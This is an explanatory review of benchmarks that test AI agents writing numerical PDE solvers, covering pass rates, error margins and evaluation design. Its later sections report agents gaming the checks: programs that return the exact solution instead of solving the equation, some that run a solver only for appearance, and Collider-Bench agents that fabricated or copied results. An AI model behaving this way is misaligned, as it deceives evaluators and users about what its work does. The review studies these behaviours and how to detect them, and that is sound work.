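With one guess, the models succeeded on 45% to 62% of tasks, but on only 34% to 50% at the high accuracy level. With repeated trials they succeeded on 66% to 81%, but typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the search. Cao and colleagues found that models sometimes jumped to settings that were too coarse and sometimes chose needlessly fine ones to be safe. Gemini's programs for the square with a hole and the elastic quarter disc missed their limits in the same two ways.

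The efficiency score should be read alongside the success rate, because the published average is a geometric mean over successes only. A model that solves two tasks with efficiencies of 1 and 0.25 averages 0.5, while a model that solves only the first averages 1. The researchers report that they reached the same conclusions with measures that include failures.

The researchers measure computation by counting arithmetic operations for 11 of their 12 simulators, which avoids the timing problems described earlier. They can do this because they know each simulator's algorithm in advance. The algorithm in an agent-written program isn't known in advance, so its evaluator would normally have to measure runtime, as the researchers do for their twelfth simulator, a compiled plasma code.

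The formula would give the disc program 7.05 / 2.16, or about 3.3, in the four published cases with measured times. The elastic program would get 1.60 / 7.53, or about 0.21, instead of failing. The other two would still get no credit, including the one that missed its accuracy limit by 10%. *PDEAgent-Bench* stores each submission's error and runtime with its verdict, so anyone can rescore the same runs with a different rule.

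## Interpreting pass rates

The main result of a benchmark like *PDEAgent-Bench* is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system's program passed all three stages. It includes any programs that returned the right values without solving the equation. *PDEAgent-Bench* measured it for eight systems on three finite element libraries. Five are language models that wrote the program directly. The other three (CodePDE, OpenHands and Mini-SWE) are agent frameworks, software that organises a model's work into steps such as planning and editing, and all used GPT-5.4. Each system had one attempt per task and got no feedback from running its program.

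| System | DOLFINx (645 tasks) | Firedrake (510 tasks) | deal.II (313 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| CodePDE | 44.7% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| OpenHands | 43.6% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Mini-SWE | 3.7% | 12.9% | 0.0% |

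These figures describe the models of spring 2026, and AI companies have released stronger ones since.

On DOLFINx, no framework did better than GPT-5.4 on its own, and Mini-SWE did far worse. That is a poor test of frameworks, whose main advantage is letting a model run and fix its code. When Dong and colleagues allowed this on their 191 tasks, Mini-SWE raised the pass rate of the older GPT-5.1 from 21.5% to 38.2%.

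Overall rates also hide large differences between equations. Gemini passed 77% of the DOLFINx tasks on the biharmonic equation, which describes the bending of thin plates, but only 21% of those on Stokes flow. On the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe faster flows, Gemini passed 6 of 28 tasks and Opus passed 16.

### Where the programs failed

Gemini's pass rate was 22 points lower on deal.II than on DOLFINx, but deal.II has fewer tasks and a different mix of equation families. Weighting Gemini's DOLFINx pass rate for each family by that family's share of the deal.II tasks gives an expected pass rate of 51.5%. The different mix therefore explains less than 3 points of the gap, provided the deal.II tasks are typical of their families.

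Runtime explains much more. The designers sort failures by the first stage a program didn't clear. Execution failures were the most common kind for most systems, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Mini-SWE rarely got any further. But on deal.II, 110 of Gemini's 313 programs were accurate but too slow. Adding its 101 passes, Gemini wrote an accurate C++ solver for 67% of the tasks, so its score of 32.3% reflects the runtime limits as much as its ability to program in C++. Opus had this problem less often, with 24.3% of its deal.II programs accurate but too slow. On Firedrake, Gemini's main problem was accuracy, and 40.2% of its programs ran but missed the error limit.

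The designers also define a pass rate for each stage, and each has a different denominator:

- execution rate = programs that ran / all programs
- accuracy rate = accurate programs / programs that ran
- runtime rate = programs that passed / accurate programs

The overall pass rate is the product of the three rates. Gemini's runtime rate on deal.II was 101/211, or 48%, although only 35% of all its programs failed at that stage.

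Stage rates help find a system's weak point, but they can mislead when used to compare systems, because each system's later stages cover a different set of tasks. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a runnable program for only 19 of 191 tasks, but 16 of those programs (84%) passed. GPT-5.1 with Mini-SWE produced a runnable program for 118 tasks, and 73 (62%) passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the higher pass rate among programs that ran, but it solved less than a quarter as many tasks.

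### How much is chance

A different set of 645 tasks of the same kind would have given slightly different pass rates. The usual 95% margin for a pass rate p on n independent tasks is

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error for Gemini's pass rate on DOLFINx is 1.96 × √(0.541 × 0.459 / 645), or 3.8 percentage points either way. On the 313 deal.II tasks, the margin is 5.2 points. For a family of only 28 tasks, it can reach 18 points, so most rankings within a single family are weak evidence.

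Gemini passed 41 more DOLFINx tasks than Opus, a lead of 6.4 points. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error for the difference would be √(3.8² + 3.9²), or 5.4 points, and the lead would only just exceed it.

But both models attempted the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Tasks that both passed or both failed don't help to separate them, so only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of tasks that only Gemini passed and c the number that only Opus passed. The difference in pass rates is (b − c)/n, and its margin is

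margin = 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If Gemini passed 71 tasks that Opus failed, and Opus passed 30 that Gemini failed, the lead would still be 6.4 points, but the margin of error would fall to 3.0. If the two models' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 324 tasks, and the margin of error would be 5.4 points again. The same tasks are usually hard for different models, so a paired comparison normally gives a smaller margin of error.

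The paper doesn't report b and c, but its family totals set a minimum for their sum. For example, Gemini passed 15 more biharmonic tasks than Opus, while Opus passed 10 more on Navier–Stokes. These gaps add up to 77 across all eleven families, so the two models disagreed on at least 77 tasks and the margin is at least 2.6 points. The sum for Opus and GPT-5.4 is also 77, which gives a margin of at least 2.7 points. Opus leads by only 1.7, so the results don't show which of those two is better. The released verdicts would give the exact number of disagreements.

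The margins don't show separately how much a system's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again. The designers ran each system once, at a setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. Gemini's programs for all three libraries cost about $41 to generate, so repeating the experiment would be cheap.

GPT-5.4's pass rates on DOLFINx vary less across families than chance would suggest, with ten of the eleven between 46.4% and 50.0%. If every task had an independent 47% chance of passing, the family rates would have standard deviations of 5 to 9 points, and such close agreement would be extremely unlikely. A similar mix of easy and hard tasks in each family probably doesn't explain it, because the other strong systems' rates vary widely. The designers don't comment on this, so it would be wise to recount GPT-5.4's family figures from the released verdicts before relying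 on them.

### Second attempts and templates

The experiment that allowed three attempts with feedback used GPT-5.4.

| Library | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Share of failed tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 46.0% | 59.8% | 26% |
| Firedrake | 38.0% | 43.7% | 9% |
| deal.II | 19.2% | 26.8% | 9% |

The designers conclude that feedback mainly helps with programming mistakes, such as compilation errors and wrong library commands, and helps much less with a poor choice of numerical method.

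Some of the gain may come from having more attempts. In the November 2026 finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 68.2% of single attempts without feedback. The estimated chance that at least one of three such attempts would succeed was 84.1%, so repetition alone would halve the failure rate. Repeated attempts would probably differ less in *PDEAgent-Bench*, because it uses a more repeatable setting. Giving GPT-5.4 three attempts without feedback would show how much the feedback contributed.

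The experiment could also understate how much feedback can help. By default, the model sees only the first 2,000 characters of its previous program. GPT-5.4's responses averaged about 1,800 tokens, probably 6,000 characters or more, so the excerpt would often leave out the part that needed fixing.

Like the best-of-several scores in CodePDE, the three-attempt score depends on having a reference to recognise a correct program.

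The program skeleton described earlier helped less. It raised Gemini's pass rate from 54.1% to 56.3% on DOLFINx, from 32.4% to 35.3% on Firedrake and from 32.3% to 35.8% on deal.II. The DOLFINx gain is a net 14 tasks, which exceeds the paired formula's margin only if the skeleton changed about 50 verdicts or fewer. The three gains total 40 tasks, which is stronger evidence of a real but small benefit, although the libraries share many tasks.

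### Why quality among passes is not a ranking

The designers also report the average root-mean-square error of each system's passing programs. On Firedrake, DeepSeek V3.2 has the lowest average, at 0.0000125. Opus's average is 0.000588, about 47 times larger. But DeepSeek passed only 14 of the 510 tasks, and 13 of those were on Poisson's equation, one of the easiest to solve accurately. Opus passed 234 tasks across all eight families. A fair comparison would use relative errors on only the tasks both systems passed.

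The averages show that passing programs can differ greatly in quality. On deal.II, the passing programs of Gemini and Opus had an average R² of 1.000 to three decimal places, while CodePDE's averaged 0.739. CodePDE's passing programs on DOLFINx averaged 0.998. The designers take the low figure as a sign that some of CodePDE's programs passed with poor solutions.

A single task with a nearly constant field could greatly lower the average R², because R² has no lower limit. CodePDE passed 77 deal.II tasks. If 76 of them had an R² of 1 and the other had −19, the average would be 0.74. The median would show whether most of the solutions were good.

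### AutoPDE's 54.5%

Dong and colleagues' system, AutoPDE, passed 54.5% of its tasks with either Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.1. This rate isn't directly comparable with Gemini's similar 54.1% on DOLFINx, because Gemini had a single attempt, without the trial runs, disclosed limits and exact solutions that AutoPDE could use. The evaluators also differed, because the one used for AutoPDE resamples each solution onto a common grid.

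The mix of tasks also differed. The 191-task set has no Burgers or wave equations, and 15% of its tasks are Navier–Stokes, compared with 4% of the 645 tasks. The researchers reported 50 Poisson tasks separately because most systems found them easy. Adding those tasks would raise AutoPDE's score with Opus 4.6 from 54.5% to 60.6%. The score for Opus 4.6 on its own would rise more, from 25.1% to 40.7%, because it passed all 50.

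Comparisons within the study are more informative, because the systems used the same models on the same tasks. With GPT-5.1, AutoPDE passed 54.5% of tasks, OpenHands 40.3% and CodePDE 11.0%, although the researchers switched off CodePDE's debugging and refinement steps. Much of AutoPDE's advantage comes from its library of written advice on numerical methods for each kind of equation. On the same 107 tasks the researchers used to test its tuning, removing the library and the step that uses it to choose a method cut the pass rate from 48.6% to 14.0%.

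### A looser accuracy limit for fluids

A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the accuracy limit was strict. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on fluid simulation. One part has 24 tasks in which a model writes a Python solver. A program succeeds if it runs, its normalised mean squared error is at most 10%, and the error falls when the evaluators refine the mesh and time step.

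The normalised mean squared error is the square of the relative L2 error:

Σ(uᵢ − rᵢ)² / Σrᵢ² = e²

A limit of 10% therefore allows a relative L2 error of √0.1, or about 32%, which is nearly 140 times the median limit in *PDEAgent-Bench*. A solver whose values were all 30% too small would meet this limit. The refinement test adds some protection, but any decrease in the error is enough to pass it, whatever the rate.

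The best model succeeded on only about 14% of the tasks, or about three of 24, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. We can't conclude from this score that these tasks are harder than those in *PDEAgent-Bench*, because the models tested here were older and the rules were different.

In another part of the benchmark, models write the input files for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulation package. A case succeeds if it runs and meets the same error limit; there is no refinement test. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 in an agent framework that retrieves files from similar simulations and reviews failed runs. It ran 84% of the 110 basic cases but succeeded on only 34%. Without the framework, it succeeded on 4.5%. On 16 harder cases designed by experts, the framework succeeded on 25%. In one of these, a flow past two square obstacles, the framework built the wrong geometry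 even though the prompt gave the obstacles' positions.

The 110 basic cases are variations on 11 tutorials, so they provide less evidence than 110 unrelated cases would. If outcomes within a group of m similar tasks have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten cases per tutorial and a correlation of 0.5, it would rise from 9 points to 21. *PDEAgent-Bench* also generates its tasks from templates, so its margin of about 4 points is probably too small.

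### Grading the tests that models write

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 tasks based on a first graduate course in computational mechanics. Most require a component of a finite element program or a complete structural analysis, with the method specified in detail. The evaluator runs the model's function on several inputs and checks that its outputs match a reference within a small tolerance. Each model had five attempts at each task. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 30 tasks at least once and 26 of them every time.

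The models also had to write tests for the same functions. A test succeeds only if it accepts the correct program and rejects every faulty version the researchers assigned to it. One task asks for the stiffness of a beam, which depends on two numbers, I_y and I_z, that measure how strongly the beam's cross-section resists bending in each direction. One faulty version swaps the two.

Checking that the stiffness matrix is symmetric doesn't catch the swap, because both matrices are symmetric. A better test fixes one end of the beam, applies a force F to the other and compares the deflection with the textbook formula for a beam of length L and material stiffness E:

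deflection = F L³ / (3 E I_y)

With I_y = 0.04 and I_z = 0.06, the faulty program returns a deflection one third too small, and the test rejects it. If I_y and I_z were equal, even this test would accept the faulty program. GPT-5 was the best model at writing tests, with an average success rate of 73.8%. This rate measures how well a model catches the faults the researchers chose, and the model may do better or worse on others.

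### Newer models on harder tasks

Hamdi and colleagues extended *FEM-Bench* with 17 harder tasks and gave 15 models five attempts at each. These are the results for the five models with the highest single-attempt scores, apart from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which tied with Claude Opus 5:

| Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed | Tests succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
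| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 87.6% | 71.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% | 64.6% |

The researchers estimate both three-attempt rates from the ten possible groups of three among the five attempts. If a model succeeds three times out of five, every group contains at least one success, but only one group contains three. Its rates on that task are therefore 60% for one attempt, 100% for at least one success in three attempts and 10% for three successes in three. The 100% figure matters to someone who can recognise the correct program, and the 10% figure to someone who needs the system to be right every time.

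Fable was the best model at writing programs but only average at writing tests, where Astra did much better. Fable's lead over Astra in writing programs is less certain. The study publishes each model's successes on every task, so the two can be compared task by task. Fable leads by 4.7 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, or 19 if the pairing is ignored. The margin is large because there are only 17 tasks, and some are versions of the same problem with more or less of the code supplied.

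Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on DOLFINx in the spring, was only 2.4 points behind Gemini 4 Argon here. With so few tasks, this gap doesn't show how much better the newer models would do on *PDEAgent-Bench*.

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. In a simple framework, Opus 5's chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and its chance of three successes rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance of at least one success rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but the chance of three stayed at about 38%. Some models did worse as agents because they ran out of budget. On one task, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five direct attempts but in none with OpenHands, because every run used up its two million tokens before submitting a program.

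Pairing Astra as the programmer with Fable as a separate tester gave the best results, raising the chance of three successes in three attempts to 88.8%. Fable could run each program but couldn't see the source code, and it decided when to submit.

One run with the roles reversed shows how the testing helped. Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution to about 11 decimal places but failed 7 of Astra's 15 tests. After Fable corrected one error, Astra shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally but didn't. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's own checks.

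It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two roles. Fable and Astra were among the strongest models in the study, and the researchers didn't test either as a single agent that could run and revise its own code.

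## Programs that pass without solving the equation

When a task has a manufactured solution, an agent can often find the right values without solving the equation, because it can infer them from the data that define the task.

### How a task gives away its answer

As mentioned earlier, the boundary condition that the agent receives in the disc task from *PDEAgent-Bench* is also the hidden solution:

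u = exp(−r²)

where r is the distance from the centre of the disc. A program could evaluate this formula at every grid point, write NaN outside the circle and save the file, in little more time than Python takes to start. Its error would be at most about 10⁻¹⁶, and the limit is 10⁻⁶.

The other three published tasks have the same weakness. In each one, the boundary expression shown to the agent is the hidden solution, so a program that only evaluates it on the grid would pass. For the elastic quarter disc, the program would also have to combine two components into a distance. This is an inference from the printed task records; the designers do not report it. They write that the agent's part of the record "does not expose the target solution field", which is true only in that nothing labels the formula as the solution.

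Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have used the shortcut. The designers say all four of its programs really solve the equations with finite elements, and the errors, between 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, are far too large for a program that evaluated the formula. Three of the four programs failed, so copying the boundary formula would have scored better than solving the equations.

The designers could have hidden some of these formulas without changing the problems. The value of r is 0.4 everywhere on the disc's edge, so they could have given the boundary condition as the single number exp(−0.16), or about 0.852. In the convection–diffusion task, the formula is zero on all four edges, so they could have given the boundary condition as zero.

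But the source term gives away the answer too. For the disc, with k = 8, it works out as

f = −(60 + 4r²) exp(−r²)

An agent that sees this might guess that the solution contains the same exponential and try u = A exp(−r²). Putting the guess into the equation gives the source multiplied by A, so A must be 1. The guess also has the right value on the edge, and the problem has only one solution, so the agent has found it. Problems that change with time reveal even more, because the initial condition is the solution's formula at time zero.

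A model that is given the exact solution won't necessarily use it. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the prompts for manufactured tasks included the exact solution, but when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each program in a single attempt, only 31% of its programs ran. This suggests that many of them did more than evaluate the formula, since a program that only did that would rarely crash. The researchers also read 205 programs for convection–diffusion problems and found that the systems had chosen standard methods for solving the discretised equations. However, a program can call a solver and still return the formula, so the choice of method doesn't show how the output was produced.

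### Counting the shortcuts

Linghu and Wang built PDEViBench to measure how often programs pass without solving the equation. Its 290 tasks cover the Poisson, Helmholtz, heat, wave and Burgers equations and linear elasticity, which describes how solids deform. In the main experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2, attempted each task five times. A coding guide prescribed a finite difference solver, but the prompt did not prohibit working out the exact solution. In ten of the Burgers tasks, the description of the source term included the exact solution.

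The researchers distinguish two kinds of success. An endpoint pass is a run that meets the output, accuracy and runtime checks, however the program produced its answer. In a route-valid pass, the program must also have computed the values it returns by numerically solving the stated problem. It may still use formulas for the source term and the boundary and initial data, and it need not follow the guide's method.

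| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the equation numerically | 1,037 | 71.5% |
| Evaluated the exact solution directly | 120 | 8.3% |
| Ran a solver but returned the exact solution | 5 | 0.3% |
| Failed | 288 | 19.9% |

The first three rows add up to 1,162 endpoint passes, or 80.1% of the 1,450 runs. Counting only route-valid passes lowers the score to 71.5%, a drop of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval: 6.9 to 10.4).

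One of the five programs in the third row called a solver on a single equation with one unknown, then returned the exact solution. A less obvious trick, which the researchers' definition also excludes, uses the full set of discretised equations, Au = b, where A is a matrix, u contains the unknown values and b normally comes from the source term. A program can instead start from the exact values u*, calculate b = Au*, and solve for u. The solver solves the full system, but it can only return u*, which the program already had.

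The shortcuts were concentrated in a few kinds of equation. They made up 63 of the 179 passes on the wave equation and 28 of the 196 on Burgers' equation, but none of the 48 on linear elasticity. They made up 34 of the 739 passes on the other three families combined.

On the ten Helmholtz tasks with a sign error, the shortcut could pass where a correct solver failed. Only two of the 50 runs on those tasks passed, and one of them returned the exact solution.

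### Tracing each answer to its source

Linghu and Wang classified the 1,162 passing programs using software that traces the returned array back through the code to the computation that produced it. They also used expert reading and reran a few programs on different data.

| Method | Programs | Solved the equation | Returned the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracing | 907 | 907 | 0 |
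| Expert reading, error below 10⁻¹⁴ | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Expert reading, sample of the rest | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Rerun on changed data | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The limit of 10⁻¹⁴ works because evaluating a formula produces only rounding error, whereas a typical solver on these tasks is off by 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Two experts in numerical methods read all 125 programs below the limit and another 125 with larger errors. They gave the same label to 96% of the programs, and a third expert settled the ten disagreements.

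Finding no shortcuts in the second group is reassuring, but a sample of that size can miss some. If the sample was random, the 95% upper confidence limit from the sample alone is 23 shortcuts among the 1,037 programs labelled as solvers. The automatic tracing makes a number that high unlikely.

The same limit could mislabel programs in other benchmarks. One calibration baseline in *PDEAgent-Bench* has an error of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, although the designers computed it with a numerical solver. Finite elements can reproduce a simple polynomial exactly, apart from rounding. A tiny error is therefore a good reason to read a program, but not enough to reject it. The limit could also miss a program that takes the shortcut but adds a small disturbance to the exact values to make its error look normal.

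### Rerunning the programs that experts misread

Tracing left 90 programs unclear. Only five came from the main experiment, and the rest came from later experiments in which the prompt forbade the shortcut. The two experts disagreed about 47 of the 90 and wrongly agreed that 42 others had not solved their equations.

Some of the confusion is understandable, because the exact formula did appear in the code of the 47 disputed programs. But it appeared only in the parts that calculated the source term and the initial condition, where using it is legitimate because the task supplies those data.

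Linghu and Wang settled all 90 cases by changing the problem. For example, suppose the task is Poisson's equation on a square with u = 0 on the edges, and its solution is u = sin(πx) sin(πy). The test needs a second field that is also zero on the edges but has a different pattern, such as w = sin(πx) sin(2πy). The new solution is

v = u + w/2

and its source term is

f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy) + (5π²/2) sin(πx) sin(2πy)

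The researchers edited only the lines that define the problem's data, then ran the program again. A general solver returns the new solution, v, while a program with the old answer built in still returns u, a relative error of √(1/5), or about 45%. A program counted as following the change if its new error was at most the task's accuracy limit (normally 1%) or ten times its original error, whichever was larger.

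Of the 90 programs, 62 followed the change. The other 28 had errors between 8% and 110%, but they had not copied the answer either. Each had hard-coded some feature of the original problem:

- Thirteen calculated one component of a vector and set the other to half of it.
- Eight wrote their output with x and y swapped, which made no difference on symmetric data.
- Six assumed that the solution had a single wave pattern around a ring.
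- One assumed that the source term varied with time in a particular way.

The researchers reran these 28 programs on new data that kept the hard-coded feature but changed the rest, and all 28 were accurate. A program that just returned the old answer would have failed this run too. The researchers call the 28 programs instance-specific solvers and count them as route-valid.

The experts' suspicions had some basis. Of the 42 programs they both rejected, 27 were instance-specific, so they would have given wrong answers to a slightly different problem. The other 15 were general enough to handle the change.

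These misjudgements would barely have affected the main result, because only one of the 42 programs came from the main experiment. They would have mattered far more in the experiment with a pared-down coding guide, where the experts would have rejected 26 of the 76 passing programs.

The number of passes also depends on how general a solver has to be. If passing required a program to follow the changed problem, passes with the pared-down guide would fall from 76 to 54 out of 128 runs. This drop of 17 percentage points is about twice the effect of the shortcut in the main experiment. With the guide that left the choice of method to the agent, passes would fall from 77 to 71.

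The researchers tried the test on 40 programs they had already classified and on five they wrote to deceive it. The deceptive programs ran a real solver, then overwrote, averaged or otherwise adjusted its result using the exact solution. The test classified all 45 correctly, which is good evidence that it works, but its error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Forbidding the shortcut

Linghu and Wang repeated the main experiment with the same tasks and model but a stricter prompt. The new prompt required the agent to discretise and solve the equation, and forbade it to construct the exact solution on the grid even if it could infer the formula. It also warned that near-zero errors from evaluating a formula would fail a check. With this prompt, every passing program solved its equation numerically.

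| Prompt | Endpoint pass rate | Route-valid pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The two scores rank the prompts in opposite orders. The original prompt is better by 1.7 points on endpoint passes (95% interval 0.5 to 3.0), but the stricter prompt is better by 6.9 points on route-valid passes (interval 5.0 to 8.9). A developer who compared only endpoint pass rates would choose the original prompt, which produced fewer working solvers.

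The change was greatest for the wave equation. Endpoint passes fell from 179 to 167, but the number of programs that solved the equation rose from 116 to 167.

The agent could usually solve the problems it had avoided. Of the 125 runs that had returned the exact solution, 107 (86%) passed when the researchers repeated them under the stricter prompt, compared with 95% of the runs that had solved the equation the first time. So the shortcut hid some weaknesses, but the 18 runs that now failed were only about 1% of the total, and some may have failed by chance.

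Other models also complied when the shortcut was forbidden. In three reruns of the main tasks and several later experiments, agents passed 7,845 of 11,550 attempts, always with a numerical solver. The agents included Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and systems running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek passed only 42% of its attempts at the main tasks, so the shortcut could have raised its pass rate more than those of the stronger models, but none of its passing programs used it.

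We don't know whether the instruction or the warning about a check made the difference, because the prompt always contained both. The warning could also have encouraged an agent to disguise the exact solution. The researchers found no sign of this, but they reran only the programs that tracing could not classify.

### Whether Burgers tasks were harder than they looked

The Burgers equation is nonlinear, which usually makes an equation harder to solve. Yet in the main experiment the agent passed 98% of its runs on Burgers tasks and only 77% on the five linear families. Counting only route-valid passes, the rates were 84% and 70%. (The benchmark's defective tasks were all in the linear families. Without them, the linear rates would have been 88% and 79%.)

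Linghu and Wang used a regression to allow for other differences between the tasks, such as geometry and boundary conditions. When they counted only route-valid passes, the advantage of Burgers tasks fell from about 17 points to 11, and the coefficient for giving the agent a more detailed description of the numerical method rose from 0.087 to 0.141. They conclude that endpoint scores make Burgers tasks look easier than they are and understate how much a prescribed method helps.

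The experiment with the stricter prompt casts doubt on that interpretation. When the agent had to solve every equation, the advantage of Burgers tasks was about 18 points and the coefficient for the prescribed method was 0.088. Both are close to the original endpoint results and clearly different from the route-valid ones. For this agent, the endpoint scores were the better guide to which tasks it could solve.

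The discrepancy arises because a route-valid score counts a shortcut as a failure even if the agent could have solved the problem. The failing grade is correct for the program, which was not a solver. But if the agent takes the shortcut more often on one kind of task, that kind will look harder than it is. To compare task difficulty, an evaluator should forbid or remove the shortcut before measuring the pass rate.

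### Supplying the answer, or leaving none to find

In another experiment, Linghu and Wang put the exact solution in the prompt. A Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 64 manufactured tasks twice with the solution and twice without it. All 128 runs with the solution passed, as did 126 of the 128 without it. All 256 programs were numerical solvers, including 97 that advanced the solution in time steps and 74 that solved a set of finite difference equations.

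Both versions of the prompt required a numerical solution, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done if given the answer without that requirement. The contrast between the versions was also slightly weaker than it sounds, because eight task descriptions already stated the answer.

The supplied solution did make a difference on the ring task described earlier, whose source term had the wrong sign. Both failed runs were on that task. With the solution in the prompt, the agent still solved an equation numerically, but it used the solution to choose which equation to solve.

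When a task has no known formula, an agent can't use one in place of solving the equation. The researchers gave 32 such tasks to Codex with GPT-5.5 and to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and each agent attempted every task twice. All 128 runs passed, and every program solved its equation numerically.

That result shows that these agents can write working solvers when there is no formula to copy. It doesn't show how well they would do on hard problems, because the guide prescribed the numerical method and the accuracy limits were loose, between 3% and 10%. The prompt still forbade the shortcut, so the result is little evidence of what the agents would do if they had a choice.

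### The task or the agent

The benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to write numerical solvers, which engineers need because most of their equations have no exact formula. A program that uses an exact formula can pass without demonstrating that ability. The formula is still a good answer for many purposes, such as finding the temperature of a plate, and finding it takes some mathematical skill.

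Linghu and Wang attribute the shortcut to the benchmark as much as to the agent. The original prompt allowed it, and the agent usually solved the equation once the prompt forbade it. This is persuasive, but the agent's coding guide prescribed a finite difference solver, so the agent was not entirely free to choose its method. The shortcut is harder to excuse in the five programs that ran a solver and then returned the exact solution. The solver contributed nothing to their output but made them appear to follow the guide. We can't tell from the code why the agent wrote them that way.

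The agent's responsibility is clearer when the task data don't contain the answer. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce published predictions from the Large Hadron Collider by simulating particle collisions. A language model then examined each agent's files and session record, and judged that 87% of 364 runs had made a genuine attempt at the simulation and analysis, 6% had produced no valid result and 6% had fabricated their numbers. Some agents made up values instead of running a simulation, and others copied them from publications.

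Most of the fabrications came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost none. The fabrication labels come only from reading session records. Reading alone misled the experts in PDEViBench, although a full session record contains more evidence than a finished program. An error limit can catch some made-up collision data, which will often be inaccurate, but it can never catch the PDE shortcut, which produces exactly the right values.

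A benchmark can make the shortcut harder by testing each program on several hidden problems. When Cai and colleagues train a model to write solvers, they run every program on cases with different grids, output times, parameters and initial conditions, so an answer stored for one case will fail on the next. Varying the cases matters even more in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

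Varying the problem doesn't rule out every formula. If a current carries dye along at a constant speed c and the dye doesn't spread, the exact solution is the starting profile u₀ moved along by a distance ct:

u(x, t) = u₀(x − ct)

A one-line program could apply this formula to any speed and starting profile. It would pass every variation without a numerical method, but it would also solve that equation correctly and in general.

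### How far the 8.6 points generalise

Linghu and Wang tested only Codex with GPT-5.2 on the original prompt, so the interval around the 8.6 points reflects chance differences between tasks, not differences between agents. A more capable model might recognise the exact solution more often, or it might follow the guide more closely. Running several models with the original prompt would show which, but the published experiments change the agent, model and prompt together.

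The figure may not apply to *PDEAgent-Bench* either, where the prompt asks for a program that uses a particular finite element library. Linghu and Wang tested Codex with one such library, DOLFINx, on 72 tasks. Codex passed 115 of 216 runs, none with an error below 10⁻¹⁴. However, the prompt again forbade the shortcut.

*PDEAgent-Bench* releases the submitted programs along with their errors, so anyone can look for shortcuts in the existing results. The first programs to check are those that passed any of the 536 manufactured tasks with an error close to rounding error.

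## Further tests of solver quality

An evaluator can learn more about a passing program, still without reading its code, by running it again on a slightly different problem.

### Rerunning programs on changed problems

Linghu and Wang tried this on their 32 tasks without a known formula. They required a function `solve(problem_spec)` that takes the whole problem as input, and gave the agents one version of each task plus a description of the input format. Codex agents running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task once, for 64 runs in total. The researchers had edited the unclear programs described earlier before rerunning them, but here they left the code alone and changed only the input:

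| Change | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Source 35% stronger | All |
| Edge value raised from 0 to 0.125 | All |
| Output grid refined from 16 by 16 to 31 by 31 | All |
| Contrast between materials raised or inverted | Heat flow through uneven materials |
| Direction of the current, rate of spreading or rate of reaction | Flow with diffusion and a reaction |
| Inward corner moved | L-shaped plates |
| Coupling strengthened, or contrast changed | Coupled equations |

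Of the 64 runs, 34 passed the original task, and all 34 programs also passed every variant of it.

Changes to the equation or the domain are harder to fake than changes to the source or the edge value. The equations are linear, so two stored fields are enough to handle any source strength and edge value. Let u₀ be the solution to the original task, with the edges at zero, and let w be the solution with no source and the edges at 1. If the source is a times as strong and the edges are at b, the solution is

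a·u₀ + b·w

A program could therefore return 1.35u₀ for the stronger source, or u₀ + 0.125w for the new edge value, without solving anything. To prevent this, the researchers kept a structural change (to the equation or the domain) only if the best such combination differed from the new reference by at least twice the error limit.

They also built programs of known types to check the test itself. All of these passed the original tasks, but only the general solver passed every variant:

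| Constructed program | Stronger source | New edge value | Finer grid | Structural changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solver | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 64/64 |
| Combines stored fields | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 0/64 |
| Runs a solver, returns the known answer | 0/32 | 0/32 | 32/32 | 24/64 |
| Hard-codes one answer | 0/32 | 0/32 | 0/32 | 0/64 |

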